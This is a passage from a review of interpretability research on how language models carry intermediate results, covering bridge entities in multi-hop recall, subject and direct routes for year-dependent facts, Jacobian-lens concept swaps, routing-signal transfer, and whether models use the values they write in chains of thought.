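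The Gemma results show how a model can find the correct bridge entity too late to use it. Later tokens stop depending on the "Dallas" state at layer 25, so if Texas formed at that token only in layer 26, the model would have no effective way to pass it on for the second lookup. Biran and colleagues tested this kind of layer constraint with back-patching.

Gemma's errors are consistent with an unfinished second step. It answered 25 of 46 US questions and 30 of 51 international ones correctly, and most of its wrong answers gave the middle fact, such as "Florida" for the capital of the state containing Tampa. These errors do not show whether the model identified Florida too late for the second lookup or the lookup failed for another reason.

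The model can also fail for reasons other than the bridge entity forming too late. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that higher layers often fail to use a bridge entity that the model has retrieved correctly. Doubling a head's output does not make the bridge entity form any earlier, so the failures that Kim and colleagues repaired this way probably had a different cause, such as a signal that was too weak or competition from other information.

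### If no bridge entity is readable, is the answer direct?

When the director did not appear in their film task, Khandelwal and Pavlick took this as a sign that the model had answered directly. Gemma's results on international questions, such as the capital of the country containing a given city, show how this inference can go wrong. At the last token, the J-lens read the capital in the same layer as the country or earlier in 77% of these questions, as expected if the model had memorized a direct link from city to capital. But swapping the country at the city token produced the new country's capital in 98% of pairs, so the model was using the country.

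Khandelwal and Pavlick avoided this mistake by searching every token of the final query. However, the logit lens may detect a bridge entity only in later layers. At Gemma's city token, it first detected the state at about layer 22, compared with layer 7 for the J-lens. It also ranks single tokens, so Khandelwal and Pavlick looked only for the first token of each name. The lens might not rank "Martin" highly even when an activation represents Martin Scorsese.

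A lens can fail to detect even a word written in the prompt. When Gemma had to give antonyms or translations, the J-lens at layer 4 ranked the input word only about 200th at that word's own token. Swaps using either lens's directions changed the answer in at most 7% of cases, while copying the whole state from another word's run changed it in 80% to 88%. The state therefore held information about the word that the model used but the lenses could not isolate.

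Khandelwal and Pavlick have some causal evidence for a direct route. When they patched in states with a readable bridge entity, the patches generally had less effect on runs without a readable bridge entity than on runs with one. But they chose the layer and position for patching from examples where the bridge entity was easy to read, and these may be wrong for the other examples. The method also required two tasks with the same first step. No other task shared the film task's first step, so they couldn't test it, although it seems to be the clearest case of a direct answer.

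The inference would be stronger if a decoder that reliably detects directors in other prompts found none at any token of the film question. An edit could then replace the director at the film's title. If this changed the model's answer about the director's nationality but not its answer about the director's birth year, it would be good evidence that the model does not need the director to find the year. As with Ana's country, though, the model might still use the director in normal runs.

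## Can a stored state and a direct route contribute to the same answer?

In the film questions, the model might have used the director, a direct association or both. Facts that change over time make it easier to test for both, because researchers can change only the year in the question. For example, the model should complete "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" with "Real Madrid", and the same prompt for 2020 with "Juventus".

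In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) found that the year reaches the answer in two ways. On the subject route, the year changes the state at the tokens of Ronaldo's name, and the last token reads that state. On the direct route, the last token reads directly from the year, and feed-forward blocks turn what it reads into a preference for one club. The direct route bypasses only the year-dependent state at the name, so the last token still needs the information that the question is about Ronaldo.

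The study used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The questions came from TempLAMA, a dataset of facts from 2010 to 2020. Niwa and colleagues kept a combination of subject and relation, such as Ronaldo and "played for", only if the model was right for at least two years with different answers. Each question followed five completed examples about other subjects, relations and years. Most tests compared two correctly answered versions of a question that differed only in the year.

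The year always came before the name. If it came after, the name's tokens could not attend to it, so the subject route would be unavailable. Niwa and colleagues did not test other word orders, and they limit their claims to this English format.

### A 2010 version of Ronaldo

To find out where the year enters, they blocked different parts of the question from attending to it, over nine neighboring layers at a time. For a window centered on layer $\ell$, they measured the change in the probability of the right answer's first token, $c$:

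$$\Delta p(\ell)=p_{\text{blocked}}(c)-p_{\text{normal}}(c)$$

In all four models, blocking the name's tokens lowered this probability in the early-to-middle layers. Blocking the last token lowered it from the middle layers onward. Blocking the other relation words, such as "played", had much less effect.

Niwa and colleagues tested what the year changes by patching the state at the name's last token from the 2010 run into the 2020 run. This raised the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) of Real Madrid and lowered that of Juventus. The logits of answers that were right in other years changed little. The effect was strongest in the middle layers.

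The patch might have worked by adding a general signal for "2010" that is the same for every subject. To test this, Niwa and colleagues averaged the difference between the 2010 and 2020 states over other subjects and added this average to Ronaldo's 2020 state. They also stopped every later token of the question from reading the year, so that the model could not recover the answer by another path. The table shows how much of the difference between the two unmodified runs each state restored, at the layer where the two states differed most.

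| State at the name | Llama | Qwen | Ministral | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from the 2010 run | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 2020 state plus the average year difference | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.01 |

Most of the effect was therefore specific to the subject. The model builds the same state for "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo" whether the question goes on to ask about his club or something else, because the words "played for" come later. The state therefore cannot be just the answer to this question. It may already contain the club among other facts about Ronaldo in 2010, or it may combine the man and the year in a way that later layers use to find the club.

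The relation affects which attention heads read this state. In every layer of every model, replacing the relation changed how the heads divided attention to the name much more than changing the year did. Niwa and colleagues then selected the 10% of heads whose attention to the name was most sensitive to the relation, and removed what they carried from the name to the last token. This changed the model's top choice in 52% to 67% of prompts. Doing the same for random heads with similar contributions changed it in 8% to 12%, and for heads sensitive to the year, in 2% to 5%.

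This ablation is good evidence that the answer depends on reading the name, but weaker evidence about the year, because it removes everything the selected heads read at the name, including who the question is about. The evidence that the year-dependent part matters comes from the patching experiment.

### Injecting the year at the last token

To test the direct route, Niwa and colleagues changed only what the last token read from the year. At each layer, they measured how this contribution differed between the 2010 and 2020 runs, then added the difference to the 2020 run. The name's state still came from 2020. They measured the result with the margin $m$, the logit of Real Madrid minus that of Juventus:

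$$R=\frac{m_{\text{after}}-m_{2020}}{m_{2010}-m_{2020}}$$

A score of 0 means no change from the 2020 run, and 1 means the full 2010 margin.

They then repeated the injection while holding the last token's feed-forward outputs at their 2020 values, and recovery was at most 0.01. Letting those outputs change raised recovery by 0.37 to 0.49, depending on the model. Attention therefore delivered a signal about the year that did not yet favor either club, and the feed-forward blocks converted it into a preference. In unmodified runs, the feed-forward outputs began to favor the answer for the right year only in a band of upper layers.

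### Do the two contributions add up?

Researchers can change the answer by manipulating either the stored state or the direct route, but this doesn't show how the two combine. Separate tests are needed to determine whether their effects add up, whether each route's share varies from question to question, and whether one route does more when the other is weakened.

For additivity, Niwa and colleagues controlled which positions could read the year in any layer: the name and the last token, only one of them, or neither. They measured the gain $G$ in the right answer's margin over the condition in which nothing could read the year. If the routes are additive, then

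$$G_{\text{subject}}+G_{\text{direct}}=G_{\text{both}}$$

Opening both routes together produced 69% to 90% of the year's full effect. The rest depended on other tokens attending to the year. The gains from opening each route alone added up to within 5% of the joint gain in Llama, Qwen and Ministral, and to 7% less than the joint gain in DeepSeek.

The result holds for logits, not probabilities. Suppose a model rates the two clubs equally without the year, and each route adds 1 to Real Madrid's logit margin. Between these two clubs, the probability of Real Madrid is 50% with neither route, 73% with one and 88% with both. The second route adds fewer percentage points than the first, although both add the same amount to the margin.

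Additivity is also evidence against redundancy. If each route could replace the other, the gains from each route alone would add up to more than the gain from both together. In the AFGW networks that He and Wu trained to have a second route, the sum is almost twice the joint gain when gains are measured in correct answers, although the number of correct answers has a ceiling, unlike logits.

The sums also matched the joint gains closely for individual questions. The typical error was 0.05 to 0.07, compared with a median joint gain of 0.34 to 0.81. But in a quarter of the questions for Qwen, Ministral and DeepSeek, the joint gain was at most 0.02, and gains that small can match closely even if the routes don't combine in any regular way. So the averages over all questions are better evidence.

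### Politicians and football players

The balance between the routes depended on the question. Questions about which position someone held relied more on the subject route, while questions about sports teams relied more on the direct route. Three different measurements agreed, with the ranges covering the four models:

| Measurement | Position held | Sports team |
|---|---|---|
| Subject route's share of the two single-route gains | 64–75% | 20–46% |
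| Rise in the right answer's logit after patching the name, as a share of the difference between years | 0.59–0.77 | 0.29–0.50 |
| Recovery through feed-forward blocks after injecting the year at the last token | 0.16–0.23 | 0.43–0.68 |

For questions about who owns something, the subject route's share was 14% to 34% in the three models with results, and for employers it was about 50%. Facts that relied more on one route in one model tended to do so in the others, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.82 between pairs of models. This suggests that the balance depends partly on the fact itself, although Niwa and colleagues did not establish why positions and teams differ.

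Across individual questions, patching the name tended to have a larger effect when injecting the year had a smaller one (Spearman's rank correlation between −0.42 and −0.62). Both scores are fractions of the same total, so if the contributions add up to about that total, a larger share for one means a smaller share for the other. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show that the direct route takes over when the subject route is weak.

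Here is a hypothetical example with three questions. The last two columns show what would happen if researchers disabled the subject route.

| Question | Subject share | Direct share | Direct contribution without compensation | Direct contribution with full compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 30% | 30% | 100% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| C | 30% | 70% | 70% | 100% |

The shares have a perfect negative correlation whether or not the direct route compensates. Only disabling a route distinguishes the last two columns.

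### What happens when one route is weakened

Niwa and colleagues ran this test by replacing the states of the name's tokens in every layer with the states those tokens have when nothing can read the year. They then injected the 2010 signal again at the last token. Recovery through the feed-forward blocks rose by 0.17 to 0.30, which looked like compensation.

But replacing the name's states without injecting anything raised this recovery by the same amount. This probably happened because the 2020 version of Ronaldo had been supporting Juventus. Removing that support moves the margin toward Real Madrid even if the direct route does nothing new. After subtracting this effect, Niwa and colleagues found no significant change in the direct route's contribution:

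| Model | Correlation between the routes across questions | Change in the direct route after weakening the subject route | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.55 | −0.015 | −0.031 to 0.002 |
| Qwen | −0.62 | −0.045 | −0.103 to 0.003 |
| Ministral | −0.42 | 0.010 | −0.012 to 0.033 |
| DeepSeek | −0.51 | 0.004 | −0.052 to 0.092 |

The intervals for Llama and Qwen allow almost no compensation. DeepSeek's would allow an amount that is modest compared with the direct route's normal contribution, which was 0.37 to 0.49 across the models. The test weakened only the subject route, but the additivity result is also evidence against the subject route compensating for the direct one. If the subject route contributed more when the direct route was blocked, the two routes' separate gains would add up to more than their combined gain.

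### Backup layers and many neurons

Other experiments have found alternatives that a model can use but may not need. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They searched for a small set of layers that could process Merkel's name well enough for the model to answer "German". The state for her name passed only through those layers, while the skipped layers received states from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates. In their illustrative example, layers 4 and 8 were enough.

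For most facts, Hochman and colleagues also found at least one alternative set of layers, deeper and longer than the one they attribute to normal runs. These alternatives are different ways of building the state at the name, not direct routes around it. They are sufficient when the other layers carry information about Bill Gates, but this doesn't show that they contribute when the model runs normally. The time-dependent study has better evidence of joint use, because opening both routes produced a larger gain than opening either one alone.

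Recalling a fact also depends on several paths at the level of neurons, the individual units of a feed-forward block. Each neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, 2026). In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, which generally represented concepts related to the fact. They conclude that models recall facts through several interpretable paths.

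A neuron can contribute part of an answer without storing the whole fact. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel.

When many neurons must be changed, each may add a little to the right answer, or some may act as backups for others. Researchers could distinguish these cases by ablating two groups of neurons separately and then together, as He and Wu did with the two routes in AFGW.

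A single neuron in an early layer may identify an entity, while many later neurons help to retrieve each fact about it. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) identified individual neurons in early layers of Qwen2.5-7B that respond to particular people or things. For many of them, activating the neuron at a placeholder token let the model retrieve facts about the matching entity. The causal evidence was weaker in six other models.

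### Are the routes competing?

The word "competing" describes the clubs better than the routes, because raising the probability of Real Madrid leaves less for Juventus. In the questions that Niwa and colleagues analyzed, the two routes usually supported the same club. Among questions where at least one route raised the right answer's margin, both did so in 73% to 82% of cases, or 42% to 66% when the researchers required a larger gain. Both routes also helped on the same question more often than they would if they acted independently.

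Patching can make the two routes support different answers. When the name's state comes from a run with 2010 and the last token still attends to 2020, the stored state supports Real Madrid and the direct route supports Juventus. This explains why patching the name often changes the answer's score only partway. A partial change doesn't mean the stored state is unimportant in normal runs, where both routes support the same answer.

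The routes may also conflict in unmodified runs, for example if the state at the name favors an outdated club. The model would probably answer some of these questions wrongly, and the study excluded wrong answers. Measuring both routes on the excluded questions would show whether such conflicts cause errors.

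## Can one stored value serve several later computations?

The state at Ronaldo's name does not depend on the question that follows it. In principle, the same state could help a model name his club, his coach or the city he lives in. Niwa and colleagues patched it for one question at a time, so their results don't show whether one stored value can serve several purposes.

A stored value is reused, in the strict sense, when different later operations read the same state and each gives the result expected from that state's content. Suppose a state holds the value $v$, and $g_1,\dots,g_k$ are operations such as finding a country's capital, main language or continent. Changing $v$ to $v'$ in a single edit should then change the answers to $g_1(v'),\dots,g_k(v')$. For example, if a model stores "France" at "Lyon" and reuses it, replacing France with China should change Paris to Beijing, French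 to Chinese and Europe to Asia. A state that holds only the answer "Europe" would fail this test, because the model couldn't get Beijing from "Asia".

Sending a value to several modules counts as reuse only if the modules perform different operations on it. In the AFGW networks of He and Wu, several modules receive the same message, but that alone does not establish reuse.

### Directions for words the model could say

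Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran the most direct test of this kind on Anthropic's Claude models. They also introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Zahedi and colleagues used on Gemma. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes slightly. For layer $\ell$, the lens averages the effect of a small change at token $t$ on the final layer at that token and all later ones:

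$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

The average covers 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. In a single passage, a change may raise a word's probability for reasons specific to that passage. Averaging keeps the changes that generally make the model more likely to output the word, now or later. Combining $J_\ell$ with the model's unembedding for a word gives that word's direction $v_w$.

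To swap France for China, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of each direction a state $h$ contained, $c_F$ and $c_C$, and exchanged the two amounts:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(c_F-c_C)(v_C-v_F)$$

If a state contains 5 units of France and 1 of China, a swap with $\alpha=1$ leaves 1 of France and 5 of China. With $\alpha=2$, it leaves −3 of France and 9 of China. The swap changes nothing outside these two directions.

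Only about 25 J-lens directions are clearly active at a typical token in the middle layers. The study defines the J-space as the set of states that a few J-lens directions can combine to form. The J-space part of a state accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

### One swap, several questions

Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swap to prompts that used a country in different ways, such as "the capital of France is" and "France is on the continent of". After the swap, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. They then tested 16 operations, four each for countries, months, animals and number words, with 12 swaps per operation. The correct answer for the new item became the model's top choice in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was applied at double strength.

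Success rates varied widely by category. At normal strength, the swap worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries, 34 of 96 with months and animals combined, and none of 48 with number words. When it failed, the model usually kept its original answer. Failures were most common where the original state contained little of the word's J-lens direction. The model may process small numbers outside the J-space or represent them in directions that the lens does not match to the right words.

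A France direction might also contain small amounts of "Paris", "French" and "Europe", in which case the swap would change the answers directly instead of changing the country. The study tested for this with two-step questions, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 questions, such swaps succeeded 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. If the spider direction worked through a hidden "8", swapping the animals and swapping the answers should take effect at the same depth. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier, so the model used the animal before it computed the answer. This supports the country results only indirectly, because those questions had one step.

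Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the state. They averaged the model's states over prompts that implied the same middle item in different ways, and split the result into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held only 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, but in only 6% when they held the item's J-space part at its original value. The remainder therefore acted mostly by causing later layers to write the new item into the J-space.

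The swaps covered every token and a band of middle layers, so they show that different operations accept the same direction as input. They cannot show that the model wrote a value in one place and several operations read it from there. Zahedi and colleagues edited a single place, the city token in Gemma, but they asked the model only for capitals.

Some separate evidence suggests that later components read these directions widely. In the middle layers, feed-forward blocks amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random directions, but did not similarly amplify the directions that individual neurons write. A small group of attention heads copies J-space content from one token to another. When Gurnee and colleagues injected a concept into the user's message, the model later reported it in 54% of trials. Removing these heads lowered the rate to 9%, while removing random heads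 did not lower it.

### What falls outside the J-space

Some operations use the same information without reading it from the J-space. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read passages in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space at the tokens of the question that followed. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. "Hola" became "Bonjour", and the currency before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed a French sentence inserted into the text. The J-lens could read "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, including those that did not use it.

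The contrast was sharper still for line lengths. To continue a text with lines of equal width, a model has to track how many characters each line contains. While Sonnet 4.5 continued such a text, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the model was asked for the count, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it was asked for the first letter of the count, the swap changed its answer from "F" to "S". The swapped number therefore served both reporting the count and finding its first letter, although swaps of small number words had never worked. The model must also keep the count in some other form, which it uses for line breaks.

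The researchers then removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. When they did this across a wide band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Scores for judging sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding an answer in a passage hardly changed.

The paper lists one-step factual recall among the tasks that can bypass the J-space. This seems to conflict with the France swaps, which changed the answers to one-step questions. Both results are possible if the model has a second route to the answer. That route could supply the answer when the J-space is suppressed, but a strong false signal for China could still outweigh it. However, recall was sometimes affected, since removing the directions lowered scores on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge.

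Features outside the J-space mostly concern grammar and formatting, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. The lens finds little in the first third of the network, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether this reflects the model or a failure of the lens. The basic method has no single direction for concepts that take several tokens, such as "prompt injection", and it cannot show how active concepts fit together. It also cannot predict which new tasks will need the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have subjective experience, and do not claim that the models reproduce the brain architecture described by global workspace theory.

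Some evidence comes from other models. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, according to Anthropic's preface to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of responses the company invited from outside experts. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) found that editing a concept in vision-language models could change answers both to direct questions about the concept and to questions one step removed, such as what a country's capital is. The effect depended on the editing method and the choice of directions. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies the lens to looped models.

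### A routing signal at a place chosen in advance

Besides concepts like France, a model may store a signal that determines which operation it performs. *Fixed-Interface State Transfer Reveals Reuse in Controlled Routing* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied such signals in GPT-2, which had to add, subtract or copy. A trained vector at a control token steered the model toward the right operation. The researchers searched for a layer and token from which they could transfer the vector's effect to a prompt without the vector. They chose the layer and token on one set of examples, then ran the final test once on new ones. This is stricter than the back-patching of Biran and colleagues, who counted a question as repaired if any pair of layers worked.

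The chosen location was the first layer's output at the control token. The table shows how often the model selected the right operation. The weaker patch was a baseline for testing which part of the transferred state mattered.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Receiving prompt, no patch | 0.333 (chance) |
| Donor prompt with the trained vector | 0.824 |
| Receiving prompt with the transferred state | 0.799 |
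| Receiving prompt with a weaker baseline patch | 0.541 |
| Transferred state, but with the baseline's keys and values | 0.541 |
| Baseline patch, but with the transferred state's keys and values | 0.799 |

The last two rows test necessity and sufficiency. Replacing the keys and values that attention reads from the control token removed the whole advantage over the baseline, and supplying them restored it. Replacing only the keys or only the values removed part of the advantage. Accuracy fell steadily as the researchers patched deeper layers, reaching chance by the last one. At the best depth, only the control token gave strong results.

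A second task, with only addition and subtraction, shows why Lu and colleagues did not allow any training after the transfer. The transferred state reached 0.911, compared with 0.942 for the donor and 0.5 for chance. Training new vectors at other tokens eventually gave 0.940 to 0.955. Success after training therefore doesn't show that the model was already using a signal at those tokens, because training can build one there.

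The evidence from a Qwen model is weaker. Transferring the state at the operator token gave perfect accuracy, compared with 0.383 at the last token of the prompt. But in one follow-up, random keys and values with similar statistics still gave 0.863. The position of the transfer clearly mattered, but the specific content transferred may have mattered much less.

Lu and colleagues call a successful transfer "reuse" because an existing state works on new questions without retraining. The GPT-2 result only partly meets the stricter definition, because the signal worked with new inputs but always did the same job, selecting an operation. The signals also did not carry over well to other kinds of task. When the researchers applied a fixed version of their procedure to two other benchmarks with Qwen, the transferred states recovered only 3% and 10% of the donor's effect. For the task of copying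 a sequence of tokens, they had to transfer states from more of the prompt and include the queries as well as the keys and values.

### When a requested calculation does not transfer

In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested whether routing signals also transfer between ordinary prompts. If they do, taking the output of an attention head that carries the request "add" and moving it into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. The tests used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with prompts involving arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times.

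One head in Qwen's first layer looked like a good candidate on questions about clock times. Removing a group of five heads that included this one damaged these answers much more than others. Task information could be read from the selected heads, and restoring this head's original output while the model processed the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it.

Quirke then moved the head's output from a prompt that added times to one that subtracted them. This carried over general information about the addition prompt, but nothing specific to addition. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, while the corresponding rise was 1.338 in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation. Implausible answers in the same format also became more likely.

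None of the attention heads that Quirke tested passed this kind of comparison. Some had no effect. On digit questions, restoring one Llama head fully repaired the damage from removing it, but moving its output to another prompt changed the relevant log-probability by 0.001. The full set of controls covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task.

A failed transfer is informative only if the method can detect a successful one, so Quirke ran two positive controls. The first used a function vector, an average direction that represents a task and is taken from worked examples. Adding it to a Qwen prompt that left the task unclear raised success on comparisons from 26.7% to 80%, but success stayed at zero when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison. The second control used three toy transformers trained to add and subtract. One formed a compact signal for the operation,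 and patching this signal raised the rate of switching to the other operation from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest random patch. The other two did not form a strong signal, so Quirke could not use them to test the method.

Quirke also tried to change the inner operation in expressions such as $(a+b)\times c$ in Qwen. A probe could easily distinguish addition from subtraction, but adding the corresponding direction to the residual stream never produced the other operation's answer in 32 trials per direction. The upper end of the 95% interval for the success rate is 10.9%. One of the two directions barely affected the model in the multiplication problems, so that half of the result is less informative.

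Quirke leaves open the possibility that these models have a portable representation of the requested operation. The main experiments moved the outputs of selected heads, so feed-forward blocks, directions in the residual stream or larger groups of heads might carry it. Neither positive control shows that the method could detect a request carried by attention in a large model when the prompt already asks for something else.

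### Which kinds of content have passed?

The best evidence of strict reuse comes from concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, particularly countries and the language of a passage. A single change to one of these concepts redirected several different operations in the way the concept's meaning predicts. Months and animals passed this test less often, and small number words did not pass it.

The test of routing signals in GPT-2 was narrower because the signals worked on new inputs but served only one purpose. GPT-2 performed at chance on the receiving prompts before the signals were added, so the signals probably didn't have to override a strong competing instruction. The test is therefore closer to Quirke's unclear prompts than to those with an explicit instruction to perform a different operation.

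Requests for calculations did not transfer between prompts through the heads Quirke tested, but some other requests can. Variengien and Winsor moved a whole residual state from a donor prompt into the original prompt, and models then answered the donor's question about the original story instead of the original question. Their questions asked for facts stated in the story, whereas Quirke's asked for calculations and comparisons. Quirke also moved only the output of a few heads. Either difference could explain why only Variengien and Winsor's requests transferred.

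## When a model writes out its reasoning, does it use what it wrote?

The stored values discussed so far stayed inside the network. A model can also store a result by writing it into its own text, as it does in a chain of thought.

### Back to the first layer

When a model writes down a result, the result goes back in at the first layer as an input token. A model that finds Ana's country only after the layers that look up capitals can therefore still get the capital. Once it has written "France", those layers can turn the word into "Paris".

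Each written step starts a new pass through all the layers. Suppose a 32-layer model needs ten layers for one lookup. It can do three lookups that depend on each other in a single pass, but any number if it writes down each result. The number of layers then limits only what the model can do within one step.

After the model writes the country's name, later tokens can still attend to the earlier vectors and to the sentence about Lyon. They can therefore get the country from the written word, from the states that led to it, or by working it out again from "Lyon". Writing the result makes it available to every layer, but the model may not use the written word.

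### Changing a carry

In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) argue that the numbers a model writes in its reasoning work like variables in a program. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B to do long multiplication and to find the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers. When they trained the model to answer directly, it began to struggle at three-digit by three-digit multiplication and failed completely on larger numbers. With written steps, its accuracy was nearly perfect. Deleting words such as "carry" from the multiplication steps, leaving only numbers and symbols, had little effect on its accuracy.

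To test whether the model used the numbers it had written, the researchers changed one at random and let the model continue. When multiplying 8,493 by 7, the model first gets 21, so it writes 1 and carries 2. The next product is 63, which makes 65 with the carry, and the final result is 59,451. When the researchers changed the carry from 2 to 4, the 65 became 67 and the model wrote 59,471.

Such changes often carried through to the final answer, though less reliably in multiplication than in the grid task. The most common failure in multiplication was that the model apparently copied a number from the question instead of using the digits it had just written. In one problem that included multiplying 7967 by 1, changing a carry from 0 to 9 altered the next digit, but the model still gave the product as 7967.

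The stored value can be a vector instead of a word. Another version represented each number as a single vector with ten entries per digit and a 1 in the entry for that digit's value. For 47, the 1s are in the entries for "7 in the ones place" and "4 in the tens place". The model received the vector it produced as its next input, so the result still returned to the first layer. Accuracy barely changed on multiplication but fell by 9% on four-by-five grids, where the numbers were larger.

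Zhu and colleagues also merged neighboring grid results, so the model had to do up to three compare-and-add operations between one vector and the next. Accuracy held up for values with one or two digits but fell almost to zero for larger ones. A step too large for one pass fails even when every layer has access to the previous result.

These results come from a model fine-tuned on exactly these chains, and training on written traces of a running state could encourage the same reliance. Other models that reason in vectors don't always use what the vectors contain. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) moved such vectors between twin problems with different intermediate values. With the Coconut method, the other problem's values were readable in the moved vectors in 45% of pairs, but the answer followed them in only 9%.

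### Two versions of one study

A model may use a result it wrote down even if it had worked out that result before it began to write. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave nine models problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?". After seeing three worked examples, the models wrote a chain of reasoning that repeated both equations, stated that B is 5, and put this value into the equation for A to get 6. To find when each result first appeared, the researchers used probes to try to read A and B at every token and layer.

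In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe before the chain read B with 50.5% accuracy and A with 17.9%. Inside the chain, both figures exceeded 97%. The study concluded that models compute the answers while they write. An earlier version, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* by Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), had reached a different conclusion for the simple sub-answer B:

| | Earlier version | 2026 version |
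|---|---|---|
| B readable before the chain | 99.7% | 50.5% |
| A readable before the chain | 54.7% | 17.9% |
| Same sums in the probe's training and test problems | Not ruled out | Ruled out |
| Conclusion | The model solves one-step parts before the chain and the rest during it | The model computes every needed result during the chain |

The change in the test problems probably explains most of the difference. There are few sums of single digits, so a probe trained on "2+3" can learn to output 5 whenever it detects those two digits. In the 2026 version, no sum in the test problems appeared in training, which prevents this memorization.

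Both versions also used patching. In the earlier one, the researchers replaced the states at the end of B's equation in the question with those from another problem. When Qwen2.5-7B then wrote its own chain, the final answer changed to the other problem's answer in all 2,000 cases. When they forced it to continue from the original chain, the answer always followed that chain. The patched states therefore affected the answer only through the text. However, this does not show that they held B, because the patch also replaced the state at the digit that differed between the problems.

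In the 2026 version, Kudo and colleagues kept the text fixed and replaced the model's internal states one equation at a time. To write "B=5", Qwen2.5-7B relied on "B=2+3" in the chain and hardly at all on the same equation in the question. The final answer depended mostly on the last steps. This is good evidence that the model reads from the chain once it is written. It cannot show what the model had computed beforehand, because the chain repeats the equation and the model can solve it again.

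### The same problems without a chain

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* tested the same kind of problem in Qwen2.5-7B, first with direct answers. If the model works out B while reading and saves it for the answer, changing the saved value should change the answer. Consider these two problems:

| | Question | B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A=1+B, B=3+2 | 5 | 6 |
| Donor | A=2+B, B=3+1 | 4 | 6 |

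If a patch carries over only the donor's B, the model should add 4 to its own 1 and answer 5, which is wrong for both problems. After every layer, the study replaced the whole state at all five tokens between B's equation and the position that produces the answer. The predicted answer appeared in 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the state at the digit that differs, here the 2 in "3+2", produced that answer in 88% to 90%.

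So the model did not carry B on its own past the equation. Results from a few percent of pairs suggested that it might hold B weakly at the end of the equation. The digits' tokens continued to affect the answer until about layer 23 of 28, which suggests that the model combines the digits late. The experiment cannot distinguish between adding them in two steps and recalling the answer to the whole combination.

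A second test used pairs with different answers, so it could also detect a saved answer. Replacing the same five tokens gave the donor's answer in about 8% of pairs. Most of this effect came from the "=" just before the answer, so the model may begin to form the answer slightly early.

When the model writes out a chain, it is still unclear whether it holds B before it starts writing. A probe read B with 64% accuracy at that point, but the operation swap gave no clear result. In a shorter format that does not repeat B's equation, replacing the state at the end of the equation changed the value the model wrote for B in 96% of pairs. Replacing only the part of the state that encodes the copied digit changed the value just as often, so the full replacement may have altered the sum's input rather than a stored result.

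The evidence is clearer about what happens after the model writes B. When the study changed the value at that digit, the A that the model wrote four tokens later changed to match in 81% of pairs.

### Computing over dots

A model can also do useful computation while processing text that contains no results. Greenblatt found that filler after a question improved answers in some commercial models, but could not examine the models' internals. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied filler such as rows of dots in two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. Filler placed before the question, where its tokens cannot attend to the question, did not help.

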